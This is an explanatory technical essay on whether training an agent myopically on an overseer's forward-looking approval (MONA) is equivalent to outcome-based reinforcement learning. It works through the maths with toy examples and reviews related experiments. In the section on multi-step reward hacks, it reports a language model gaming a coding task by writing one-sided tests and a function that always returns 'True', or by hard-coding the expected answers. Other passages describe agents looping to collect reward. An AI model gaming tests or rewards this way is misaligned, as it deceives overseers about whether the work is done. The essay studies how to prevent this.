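# Is accurate non-myopic approval equivalent to outcome-based optimization?

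## Training on outcomes and training on approval

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training an AI system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, receives a numerical score for its actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. Much of the power of RL comes from using later scores to reinforce earlier actions. For example, a chess program that wins on move sixty also becomes more likely to play the opening that led to the win. Developers can instead have someone judge each action when the agent takes it, based on how useful they expect it to be, and train the agent only on that judgement. Some AI safety researchers favour this method because the agent is then rewarded only for plans whose merit the judge can see. A short mathematical argument appears to undermine their case, since a judge who predicted the future perfectly would give each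 action the same score as its eventual results would. Whether that makes the two methods equivalent depends on what the judge predicts, how well, and from what information.

### A booking in three clicks

Suppose an agent books restaurant tables through a web browser. The *state* is the agent's current situation, which here consists of the page on the screen and the user's request. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as clicking "Book", clicking "Menu" or picking a time. The agent's *policy* is a function from states to actions (or to probabilities over actions), and training changes that function. After each action the training system logs a number, the *reward*. In this example, the reward is 1 when the restaurant's confirmation appears and 0 at every other step.

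From the restaurant's home page, the direct route takes three actions: click "Book", pick a time, confirm. A detour through the menu takes five, because the agent has to open the menu and come back before it starts on the same three. Both routes end in a confirmed table, so the raw total of reward is 1 either way. RL usually compares routes by their *return*, a sum in which each later reward shrinks by a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

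$$G_i = r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the direct route has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and the detour has a return of $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, but with $\gamma = 1$, the two returns are equal.

The *value function* $V(s)$ is the agent's expected return from state $s$ onwards. The *Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is its expected return if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on. For an agent that goes straight to the confirmation after its first click, $Q(\text{home}, \text{Book}) = 0.81$ and $Q(\text{home}, \text{Menu}) = 0.66$. Expected return is an average over possible outcomes, so both numbers would halve if the restaurant were full half the time and gave no confirmation when full.

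Both functions depend on the agent's later behaviour as well as on the web page. If an agent always gives up before the last click, its Q-values for "Book" and "Menu" are both 0, even though the buttons haven't changed. The behaviour assumed for all the steps after the action being evaluated is called the *continuation policy*. When this policy is the best one possible, the Q-function is the optimal Q-function, usually written $Q^*$.

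### How later reward reaches an earlier click

The agent receives the reward of 1 at the third click, but the first click made it possible. Outcome-based RL is RL that gives the first click its share of the credit. One way to do this is to calculate the value of each page backwards from the reward, which is a form of dynamic programming. The page where a single click confirms the booking has a value of 1. The page for picking a time is one step earlier, so its value is 0.9, and the home page is one step before that, so its value is 0.81. Developers cannot do this calculation exactly for a language model because there are far too many states to tabulate, so they commonly use policy-gradient methods instead. These methods let the agent play out a whole episode, then make each action more or less likely according to the return that followed it, so the first click still gets credit for the confirmation.

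Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write the aim of ordinary RL as a policy that solves the following problem in every state (with the discount factor shown separately here):

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{i+1})\big] \Big)$$

The first term is the reward for the action itself, and the second is the expected value of the state it leads to. *Myopic optimization* drops the second term, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma = 0$. Each action is then trained only on the score it receives at its own step.

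On the booking task, myopic optimization of the logged reward fails. "Book" and "Menu" both earn an immediate reward of 0, so training favors neither and reinforces only the final click. This describes the training signal and doesn't settle what the agent computes internally. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained to predict one word fragment at a time still produce coherent paragraphs.

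### Putting the foresight into the score

If later rewards may not flow back, the information that "Book" is the better click has to come from somewhere else. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the method that a Google DeepMind team proposed in 2025, it comes from an *overseer*: whoever or whatever scores the agent's actions during training, whether a person, a model, or people with models to help them. The overseer looks at the action and estimates how much it improves the prospects for the rest of the task. That estimate is the *approval*, $r^A$. The training system adds it to the immediate reward, $r^I$, and optimizes the sum myopically:

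$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \Big)$$

Suppose the overseer of the booking agent thinks well of "Book" and poorly of "Menu". The choice at the home page then looks like this:

| First click | Immediate reward | Return with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Overseer's approval | Score under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book" | 0 | 0.81 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Menu" | 0 | 0.66 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The approval scores do not match the returns, and the overseer rates the menu much too low. The agent learns to click "Book" anyway, because the better click still has the higher score.

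The MONA objective closely resembles the ordinary RL objective, with approval replacing the expected value of the next state. The equivalence question arises from this resemblance, but the objectives differ in where that term comes from. In *MONA*, a blog post that shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish "foresight-via-reward", in which the scorer takes the future into account, from "foresight-via-optimization", in which the learning algorithm does so by adding up later rewards. MONA permits only foresight-via-reward. The overseer may listen to the agent's explanation of its plan, commission weeks of research or consult a prediction market, but may not wait to see how the action turns out before scoring it.

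Scoring an agent step by step therefore does not by itself make a scheme MONA. *Process supervision*, a better-known technique, also scores each step by how good it looks, but a developer can still feed those scores to a standard RL algorithm, which adds up the later scores and passes them back to earlier steps. Anyone inspecting a training scheme has to check both what the feedback evaluates and whether it is passed back to earlier steps, two choices that one of MONA's authors called "semi-orthogonal" in reply to a question under the blog post.

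### Rewards that miss the point, in two steps

Rewards are often wrong, which is the reason to give up the backward flow of credit. The *recorded reward* is the number the training system logs. The *intended value* is how good the result is in the designers' informed judgement. The booking agent's recorded reward is 1 for any confirmation, even one for the wrong evening. Reward hacking happens when an agent collects a high recorded reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it.

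Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking by the number of steps it needs. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward on its own, as when a chatbot flatters a user, who rates the answer highly. A *multi-step reward hack* is an undesired strategy that earns a high return through several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for that return but individually insufficient.

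In their coding environment, a language model receives a programming problem, writes ten tests for it, and then writes code, which the training system scores by the share of those tests it passes. A second model also grades the tests, but only for whether each is valid and correct, not for whether the ten together cover the problem. This grade carries a tenth of the weight of the code score. One problem in the dataset is to write a function that decides whether a triangle is isosceles. Ten tests that all use isosceles triangles would each be valid, with the correct answer "True", but a function that returns "True" for every input would pass them all. The hack needs both the one-sided tests and the useless function, because the function would fail a varied set of tests, and the tests earn nothing extra until some code exploits them.

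Outcome-based RL can find this combination because the high code score reinforces the choice of easy tests. Under myopic optimization, the test-writing step trains only on the grader's verdict, so ten easy, correct tests do no better than ten varied ones. With the same scores in both runs, the model learned the hack under ordinary RL but not under MONA. It can still use a cruder hack within the second step alone, writing code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer from a list. The MONA paper acknowledges that the method does not prevent this and relies on people finding single-step hacks easier to catch.

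### The claim, and where it came from

The claim examined here is that if an overseer's approval exactly matched the long-term value of every action, training an agent myopically on that approval would select the same behaviour as training it on outcomes.

Critics take this to mean that approval good enough to produce a useful agent also brings back the dangers of outcome training. Proponents reply that approval and outcomes differ in practice, and that those differences are the reason to use the method.

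The test-writing hack shows why neither side can immediately dismiss the other. If an overseer predicted the code score perfectly and used that prediction as approval, they would rate the one-sided tests above the varied ones and so teach the hack. The grader in the experiment was useful partly because it did not try to predict that score.

The idea of training on approval is older than MONA. In 2014 Paul Christiano, in *Approval directed agents*, offered it as an alternative to machines that pursue goals of their own. His agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a human, Hugh, would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Richard Ngo argued the opposing case in 2020 in *Arguments against myopic training*, doubting that the safety benefits were clear enough to justify making the overseer predict consequences instead of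 observing them. MONA appeared in January 2025, and Farquhar and colleagues presented it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One of them recalls getting the idea from Christiano or his blog posts, and also from the researcher Jonathan Uesato, who had probably got it from Christiano too. One limitation they list, which they trace to discussions such as Ngo's, is that an agent might reason its way into committing its future selves to a plan even though training never rewarded it for doing so. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the code for the simplest of the MONA paper's three environments and replaced its ideal overseer with ones that learn from data.

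Someone who has to decide whether a particular approval scheme is outcome-based RL under another name can work through these questions in order:

1. Does the approval function coincide with the value function of some reward, and if so, which reward?
2. Whose behaviour does the overseer assume for the steps after the scored action, and how much return does the agent lose when the scores are off?
3. Suppose the best policy is the same under both methods. Do they still differ in what the agent learns along the way, or in what it gains by influencing later events?
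4. When someone calls the approval accurate, do they mean that it predicts the recorded reward or the intended value?
5. What information reaches the overseer before the score is final? Does any of it come from what happened, or what a simulation showed would happen, after the action, and what have experiments found with approval of that kind?
6. Can an overseer be accurate enough to train an agent worth having and still disagree with the recorded outcomes where those outcomes mislead?

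## Writing approval as a value function, and recovering the reward behind it

Given a reward, an overseer can construct approval scores that lead a myopic agent to the best behaviour for that reward. Conversely, given any approval scores, a developer can construct a reward for which the behaviour those scores lead to is best. Both derivations take a few lines of algebra. The second proves less than it seems to, because it works even for absurd approval scores.

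### From a reward to an approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove the forward result in an appendix, as Theorem B.3 (C.3 in the paper's revised version). They model the task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Let $V^*$ be the value function of an optimal policy under the task's original reward. Approval is ideal, in their terms, when it equals the optimal value of the next state. With the discount factor written out, that means

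$$r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows the action. The score under MONA is the immediate reward plus the approval, so it becomes

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\big] = Q^*(s,a)$$

and a myopic agent picks whichever action has the highest $Q^*$.

Choosing the best action one step at a time gives the best policy overall because each $Q^*$-value already assumes the best continuation. If the agent always takes the top-scoring action, then $V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}[r_0 + \gamma V^*(s_1)]$. Substituting the same equation for $V^*(s_1)$, and then for each later state, gives after $n$ steps

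$$V^*(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{n-1}\big] + \gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_n)\big]$$

If $\gamma$ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the last term shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows. If every episode ends, the last term is 0 once the episode is over. Either way, only the agent's own return remains, so it equals the best return possible.

An example task has two states and $\gamma = 0.9$. In $s_0$, "left" gives a reward of 0 and leads to $s_1$, while "right" gives a reward of 3 and ends the episode. In $s_1$, action $a$ gives a reward of 5, action $b$ gives a reward of 1, and both end the episode. Without approval, a myopic agent would go right, since 3 is greater than 0. The best value available in $s_1$ is 5, so ideal approval is $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ for "left" and 0 for "right". Adding reward and approval gives 4.5 for "left" and 3 for "right", so the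 agent goes left and then takes $a$.

Farquhar and colleagues describe the theorem as an "existence proof" that MONA can find an optimal policy for any task if the approval is good enough. They don't claim that overseers can supply such approval. The policy is optimal for the task's original reward, including any flaws in it, and the approval scores assume that the agent will act optimally afterward. An overseer who predicted what a weaker agent would do next would give different scores.

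A myopic agent needs only the right ranking of actions within each state, so the overseer could add 100 to both scores in $s_0$ and subtract 7 from both scores in $s_1$ without changing any choice. If an algorithm adds up scores from different states, such shifts can change its choices.

### From an approval to a reward

Ngo gave the backward construction in *Arguments against myopic training*. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's whole score for an action, with immediate reward and approval combined in one number, an option that Farquhar and colleagues leave open for practical use. Now define a reward by

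$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

where the second term is 0 if the action ends the episode. The score $M(s,a)$ includes what the overseer expects to come of the action later. Subtracting the discounted best score in the next state removes that expected future, and leaves the part that belongs to the current step.

To check that $M$ is the optimal Q-function for this reward, add the discounted future back in:

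$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a') = M(s,a)$$

This is Bellman's optimality equation. When $\gamma$ is below 1 and scores are bounded, its only solution is the optimal Q-function for $R$, so $M$ is that function. Outcome-based RL on $R$ therefore has the same best actions in every state as myopic training on $M$.

The two-state task shows what the formula does with good and bad approval:

| Action | Original reward | Accurate score | Reward recovered from it | Mistaken score | Reward recovered from it |
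|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 2 | −1.6 |
| "right" | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $a$ | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With accurate scores, the formula returns the original rewards. For "left" it gives $4.5 - 0.9 \times 5 = 0$. The other three actions end the episode, so there is nothing to subtract and their rewards equal their scores.

The mistaken overseer underrates $a$, overrates $b$, and gives "left" a 2. The recovered reward for "left" is $2 - 0.9 \times 4 = -1.6$, although the environment has no such penalty. The negative reward comes from an inconsistency in the overseer's scores, since someone who thought $b$ was worth 4 should have scored "left" at 3.6, not 2. An outcome-based agent with the recovered reward would value "left" followed by $b$ at $-1.6 + 0.9 \times 4 = 2$, so it would go right, which it values at 3. The myopic agent also goes right.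 Both agents miss "left" followed by $a$, which is actually worth 4.5.

The formula therefore moves the overseer's mistakes into the reward without correcting any of them. The recovered reward matches the original everywhere only if the overseer's table is exactly $Q^*$. Small errors stay small at this stage. If every score is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, every recovered reward is within $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ of the original, or $1.9\varepsilon$ here.

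Random transitions make the recovered reward look odd even when the overseer's approval is accurate. Suppose another action has a reward of 0 and leads to $s_1$ half the time, but otherwise ends the episode. Its true value is 2.25. The formula gives a reward of $2.25 - 4.5 = -2.25$ when the agent reaches $s_1$ and $+2.25$ when the episode ends, so a developer reading the logs would see a penalty for the better result. The average is still the original reward of 0, and the best policy does not change. The developer could log the average instead, but would need to know the transition probabilities.

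### Where the recovery fails

The equivalence requires discounting or some guarantee that episodes end. Suppose one action, "wait", leads back to the same state, while "finish" ends the episode, and the overseer scores "wait" at 2 and "finish" at 1, so a myopic agent waits forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the recovered reward is $2 - 1.8 = 0.2$ for waiting and 1 for finishing. Waiting forever then adds up to $0.2 / (1 - 0.9) = 2$, which beats 1, so the outcome-based agent waits as well. With $\gamma = 1$, the recovered reward for waiting falls to 0. The outcome-based agent earns 0 by waiting forever and 1 by finishing, so it finishes, unlike the myopic agent.

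The recovered reward must also be allowed to depend on the action. Some researchers define reward on states alone, and one objection to Ngo's formula is that such rewards cannot reproduce every approval table. Suppose the booking agent can reach the page for picking a time either by clicking "Book" or by following an advertisement, and the overseer scores the click at 2 and the advertisement at 1. Both actions have the same starting page and the same ending page, so a reward that depends only on pages is the same for both. The future from the second page is also the same, so the two Q-values are equal for any choice of page rewards and cannot match the overseer's scores.

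The objection is correct, but designers can usually avoid the problem by including the last action in the state. "The time page, reached through an advertisement" is then a different state from "the time page, reached by clicking Book", so a reward for arriving can differ between them. Language-model agents often record the last action already, because their state includes a transcript of what they have done. Anyone relying on the equivalence should still check which kind of reward it assumes, especially in a small simulated environment where the state is only a position on a grid.

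The formula also assumes that $M$ is one fixed table. If an overseer's standards change during training, the recovered reward changes too, and an agent trained on the earlier reward no longer optimizes the overseer's current approval.

### Some reward fits any behaviour

Ngo concluded that for any approval feedback, some reward feedback would favour the same optimal policy. This is true, but it is also true of any behaviour at all. In a task that never ends, with $\gamma$ below 1, a developer can make any policy optimal by giving a reward of +1 for each action that follows it and −1 for each action that departs from it. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, use this as an example of a reward that conveys a policy and nothing about the goal of the task. They also consider it a plausible account of how people train agents, since participants in their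 experiments described their own strategies in similar terms. Where episodes can end, the agent may get more total reward by departing from the policy once to prolong the episode and collect more +1s. Giving 0 for following the policy and −1 for departing from it removes that incentive.

Suppose an overseer gives the prescribed action an approval of 1 and every other action −1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the recovered reward in the middle of an episode is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ for the prescribed action and $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$ for any other. The agent earns the same 0.1 each time it takes the prescribed action, regardless of the outcome. Now suppose instead that the overseer of the booking agent scores each click at its true Q-value, so that "Book" gets 0.81, picking a time gets 0.9 and confirming gets 1. The recovered reward is then $0.81 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0$ for the first click, 0 for the second, and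 1 for the confirmation.

A reward can be recovered from either overseer's scores, but only the second overseer's reward is given for an outcome. Someone judging an approval scheme can therefore ask what the equivalent reward is given for, rather than whether one exists. Even without a full table, a developer can spot-check single transitions by comparing an action's score with the discounted best score at the next step. If the differences are near 0 until the task succeeds, the overseer is in effect predicting success. If they are large and depend on the kind of action taken, the overseer is enforcing a procedure.

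Ngo's construction rules out the argument that approval feedback inherently excludes some dangerous policies, because a sufficiently strange or mistaken table $M$ can select any policy that a reward can. An argument that approval is safer has to rest on the scores that overseers actually give, or on what happens during learning.

Developers also have little practical reason to convert approval into reward. An overseer who has scored an action has already judged how much it contributes to later success. After a conversion to $R$, the agent would have to work this out again from delayed rewards. Knox and Stone point out that with $\gamma = 0$, learning a value function reduces to supervised learning, where the agent fits known scores and researchers have more tested tools.

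### What happens when an algorithm adds approvals up

The equivalence is between myopic training on $M$ and outcome-based training on $R$. A developer who uses $M$ instead of $R$ in an outcome-based algorithm gets a different objective, often a bad one.

Suppose "stay" leads back to the same state and the overseer approves it at 1, while "finish" ends the episode and the overseer approves it at 2. A myopic agent finishes at once. An agent that sums approval with $\gamma = 0.9$ gets 2 for finishing at once, but if it stays $n$ times first, it gets

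$$1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1} + 2 \times 0.9^{\,n} = 10 - 8 \times 0.9^{\,n}$$

The total rises with each delay and approaches 10, so the agent stays forever. It does so for any $\gamma$ above 0.5. Ngo's formula avoids this by subtracting the future value that the approval already includes. The recovered reward for staying is $1 - 0.9 \times 2 = -0.8$, so staying forever earns a total of $-8$, while finishing still earns 2.

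The problem remains even when approval is accurate. On the booking task, the direct route has true scores of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which give a discounted sum of 2.43. Opening the menu has a true score of 0.66, and going back has a true score of 0.73. An agent that takes this detour and then books collects 3.28, and one that moves between the menu and the home page forever collects about 6.9. Each click's score includes the prospect of a confirmed table, so an agent that adds up the scores gets credit for the same table repeatedly and collects the most if it never books.

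Process supervision has the same problem if its step scores reflect long-term usefulness and a developer uses them as rewards in a standard RL algorithm. The resulting agent optimizes neither the outcome nor the overseer's approval of individual steps.

### Human trainers and long horizons

Knox and Stone had predicted a failure of this kind in agents that learn from human feedback, and called it the "positive circuits" problem. In earlier experiments, people had given far more positive feedback than negative. In one set, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive feedback in total, even though some of their agents performed very badly. An agent that sums such feedback can get a higher total by walking in circles than by reaching a goal that ends the episode.

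To test this, Knox and Stone recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to teach a simulated robot to find water on a 30-cell grid, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Trainers pressed one key for reward (+1) and another for punishment (−1), and decided for themselves what to reward. The agent learned a model that predicted the trainer's feedback, then planned against the model with one of five discount factors. It recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, so its planning was close to optimal, and they could attribute differences between groups to the objective rather than to a weak optimizer.

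Training ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, the groups for $\gamma$ = 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 and 1 had 10, 8, 10, 7 and 7 trainers. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The number of agents that reached the water all five times differed significantly between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03) and between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006), but not between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.7$. Of the 42 feedback models, 35 contained at least one loop with positive total feedback, so an agent maximizing the undiscounted sum would never have gone to the water. Even among trainers who punished more than they rewarded, half created such a loop.

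These groups were small, and the trainers adapted to the agent they were training. At $\gamma$ of 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one trainer in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. An overseer who adapts in this way does not have a fixed table $M$.

In a second analysis, Knox and Stone removed the adaptation by training new agents on fixed feedback models with different discount factors. They used 19 models from an earlier study in which people had taught a myopic agent to drive a simulated car out of a valley. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 did. With every model, the agent received more predicted human reward per episode at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, even though it did worse at the task. Knox and Stone caution that people might have given different feedback if they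 had known they were teaching a long-sighted agent. But this analysis is more relevant to MONA-style approval, because a MONA overseer also gives scores for myopic use.

Long horizons worked when the robot could keep earning reward after reaching the goal. In a further experiment with 20 to 23 trainers per group, the robot returned to the start after finding the water and continued from there. Success was then roughly equal for every $\gamma$ below 1. The same change fixes the "stay" and "finish" example. If finishing leads back to the start, an agent that finishes every time collects $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, which is more than the 10 it collects by staying.

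The agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ had also learned more than a single route. When Knox and Stone blocked the best path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents in that group still reached the water, compared with 1 of 14 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 1 of 12 at $\gamma = 1$, and none at lower values. A myopic agent lacks this ability, since its trainer has to approve the right action in each new situation. But the long-sighted agents depended on near-perfect planning. When Knox and Stone repeated the continuing task with a planner that updated mostly nearby cells, as many RL algorithms do in environments too large to search completely, the average time to first reach the water rose from 93 steps to 272.

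### Value mistaken for reward

In these experiments, the developers knew they were adding up human feedback. Developers can also do this by accident, when they learn a reward function from the judgements of people who have already taken the future into account. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reviews several studies in which this happened. In one of them, Ho and others (2015) found that people's feedback often reflected how good an action was compared with the best one available. An algorithm that treated the feedback as immediate reward could produce an agent that stayed in unrewarding states.

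Ho's participants were reporting a quantity that resembles the *advantage* of an action, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for all others. In the two-state task, "left" and $a$ have an advantage of 0, "right" has −1.5, and $b$ has −4. According to Marklund and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox and others, 2024) found that the optimal policies stay the same when an agent treats the exact optimal advantage as its reward. It also found that agents that maximized a learned approximation of the advantage did poorly in a set of tasks that end.

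Ngo's formula explains the first result. If $M$ is the exact advantage, the best score in every next state is 0, so the formula subtracts nothing and the recovered reward is $M$ itself. Summing the scores is harmless in this special case, but not after a small, uniform error. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and finishing now is worth 1. Waiting one step has an advantage of −0.01, because it only delays the reward. If the overseer scores everything 0.1 too high, waiting gets 0.09 and finishing gets 0.1. A myopic agent still finishes, because finishing still scores higher. An agent that adds up the scores can wait forever and collect $0.09/0.01 = 9$. This kind of error is plausible in practice, since Knox and Stone's trainers tended to be generous.

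Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a learned reward mixes the true reward with the value of a state. They say that a proxy reward $\hat r$ *conflates* the two to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$$

with $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. One might expect this to do little harm, since it pays the agent for reaching states that people consider promising. They construct a three-state environment in which it does severe harm. A "common" state pays 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step. It then reaches an "instrumental goal", which pays −1, and can either stay there or move on to the "terminal goal", which pays a large amount $M$ (a number here, not an approval table) and returns it to the common state. The agent's aim is the highest average reward per step.

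With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the proxy reward is $M/20 = 5$ at the instrumental goal and matches the true reward everywhere else. The agent then stays at the instrumental goal, because staying gives a proxy reward of 5 per step and continuing round the cycle gives about 1.03. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the same thing happens once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

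They expect trouble wherever an agent can reach the rewarding state only rarely but can stay in a promising, unrewarding state indefinitely. They acknowledge that their formal definition is probably too strict for real systems, but they cite an Atari game in which an agent with a learned reward behaved this way. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high for going up the ladder, and the agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. They credit the case to a 2018 study by Ibarz and others and cite its video, but *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), attributes it to a 2017 paper by Christiano and others.

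A common method of learning rewards can produce a value function instead of a reward function. The developer asks people which of two short behaviour clips they prefer, then fits a reward function on the assumption that they compared only the rewards within each clip. Van Roy gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If neither clip reaches the treasure, people should be indifferent under that assumption, but they will probably prefer the clip in which the robot moves closer. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single transitions by adding the value of the final state to the reward within the clip, then with unlimited data the learned "reward" is $V^*$ plus a constant.

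In the three-state example, that would set the learned scores at about 0 for the common state, 97 for the instrumental goal and 99 for the terminal goal. An agent that maximizes the average of these scores stays at the instrumental goal, where it gets 97 per step, compared with about 1.9 per step for the full cycle. A myopic agent that scores each action by the state it leads to would act correctly on the same scores. It would try to leave the common state, and it would move on from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal because 99 is more than 97.

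## Whose future the approval predicts, and how much errors cost

The long-term value of an action depends on what the agent does next, so "accurate approval" is undefined until we specify the continuation policy, meaning how the agent will act afterwards. Two overseers who understand a task perfectly can still score the same action differently if they assume different continuation policies.

### Three accurate scores for one action

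In the earlier two-state task, with $\gamma = 0.9$, "right" gives a reward of 3 and "left" leads to a choice between $a$ (reward 5) and $b$ (reward 1). Suppose an agent early in training picks between $a$ and $b$ at random, while the overseer, doing the task alone, would always pick $b$ out of habit.

| Behaviour assumed in $s_1$ | Value of $s_1$ | Score for "left" | Score for "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
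| Best possible: always $a$ | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| The agent's own: $a$ or $b$ with equal chance | 3 | 2.7 | 3 |
| The overseer's own: always $b$ | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |

None of these scores contains a mistake about the task, but only the first makes "left" the better choice.

Approval that assumes the best possible continuation leads a myopic agent to the optimal policy, according to Theorem B.3 of the MONA paper. The overseer's forecast may be false at first, since the agent still takes $b$ half the time, but training makes it true as the agent learns to prefer $a$ in $s_1$, where $a$ is worth 5 and $b$ is worth 1. This works only if the agent can learn the best action in every state it reaches.

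### Predicting the agent's own behaviour

If the overseer predicts what the current agent will do, the two methods match more closely. They make the same updates during training, apart from one weighting factor, and training ends up in the same place.

Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and let $J$ be its expected return. Policy-gradient methods adjust $\theta$ in the direction that raises $J$ fastest. That direction is

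$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\; G_t\Big]$$

where $G_t$ is the return from step $t$ onwards. The gradient of the log-probability is the change in $\theta$ that makes action $a_t$ more likely, and the return sets how strongly to push. Averaged over everything that can happen after the agent takes $a_t$ in $s_t$, the return $G_t$ is by definition $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, the Q-function under the agent's own continuation. Replacing one with the other leaves the expectation unchanged:

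$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\; Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This is the *policy gradient theorem*. Now suppose the overseer scores every action at exactly $Q^\pi$ and the developer trains the agent myopically. Each score then affects only its own action, and the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t|s_t)\; Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

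The only difference is the factor $\gamma^t$, which gives less weight to actions late in an episode. The difference disappears when $\gamma = 1$, and developers often drop the factor from outcome-based RL anyway. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018), for instance, leaves it out of its algorithm's update.

The two-state task is small enough to check by hand. If the agent goes left with probability $p$ and takes $a$ with probability $q$, its expected return is

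$$J = 0.9\,p\,(1 + 4q) + 3(1-p)$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 0.5, raising $p$ changes $J$ at a rate of $2.7 - 3 = -0.3$, which is the difference between the overseer's two scores in $s_0$. Raising $q$ changes $J$ at a rate of 1.8. The myopic rate is 2, because the agent reaches $s_1$ half the time and the scores there differ by 4. It is higher than 1.8 because it leaves out the factor $\gamma$. Under either method, the agent at first goes left less often and takes $a$ more often. Once $q$ passes 7/12, "left" is worth more than 3 and both methods start to raise $p$. The overseer has to raise the score for "left" from 2.7 towards 4.5 as the agent improves.

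RL researchers already use this arrangement and call it *actor-critic*. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second model that estimates $Q^\pi$ and scores the actor's actions. An overseer who predicts the agent's own continuation does the critic's job. The overseer's approval matches the credit from outcome-based RL on average, but a single observed return is noisier than a forecast. If the restaurant is full half the time, outcome-based RL credits "Book" with 0.81 in some episodes and 0 in others, while the overseer gives it 0.405 every time.

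Of the several ways to construct approval that Farquhar and colleagues discuss, the one they expect to be the right choice most often is close to this case. The overseer predicts how useful an action will be, assuming the agent will keep acting, but without seeing what it does next. They used this kind of approval in their main experiments. A perfect prediction of this kind would reproduce actor-critic training, so any difference must come from what the overseer fails to foresee or chooses not to count. A critic usually learns from the rewards that follow the agent's actions, which a MONA overseer is not allowed to consult.

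### Predicting what the overseer would do

An overseer may find it easier to judge how well they would do if they took over after the agent's next action. Farquhar and colleagues analyse this case in Theorem B.4 (C.4 in the revised paper). Let $\mu$ be the overseer's own policy, and let approval be $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s')]$. Adding the immediate reward gives the action a total score of $Q^\mu(s,a)$, which is the expected return if the agent takes this one action and the overseer takes all later ones.

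Under the theorem, an agent that picks the top-scoring action in every state gets at least as much expected return as the overseer would, wherever it starts. The best action in a state scores at least as well as whatever the overseer would have done there, so

$$V^\mu(s_0) \le \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma V^\mu(s_1)\big]$$

when the agent chooses the first action. The same inequality holds at $s_1$ and at each later state. Substituting it repeatedly replaces the overseer's steps with the agent's one at a time, until the right-hand side is the agent's own return. Textbooks call this the policy improvement theorem. Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA as a "1-step" improvement over the expert and imitation as a "0-step" one. Their comparison assumes perfect optimization in both cases and counts only observed reward.

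One step of improvement can fall well short of the optimum. In the two-state task, the overseer goes right from $s_0$ and would take $b$ in $s_1$. The agent learns to take $a$ in $s_1$, which raises the value of that state from 1 to 5. But it still goes right from $s_0$ and earns 3, although it could earn 4.5 by going left and then taking $a$. To do that, it would have to differ from the overseer in both states, and going left looks bad to an overseer who imagines taking $b$ afterwards.

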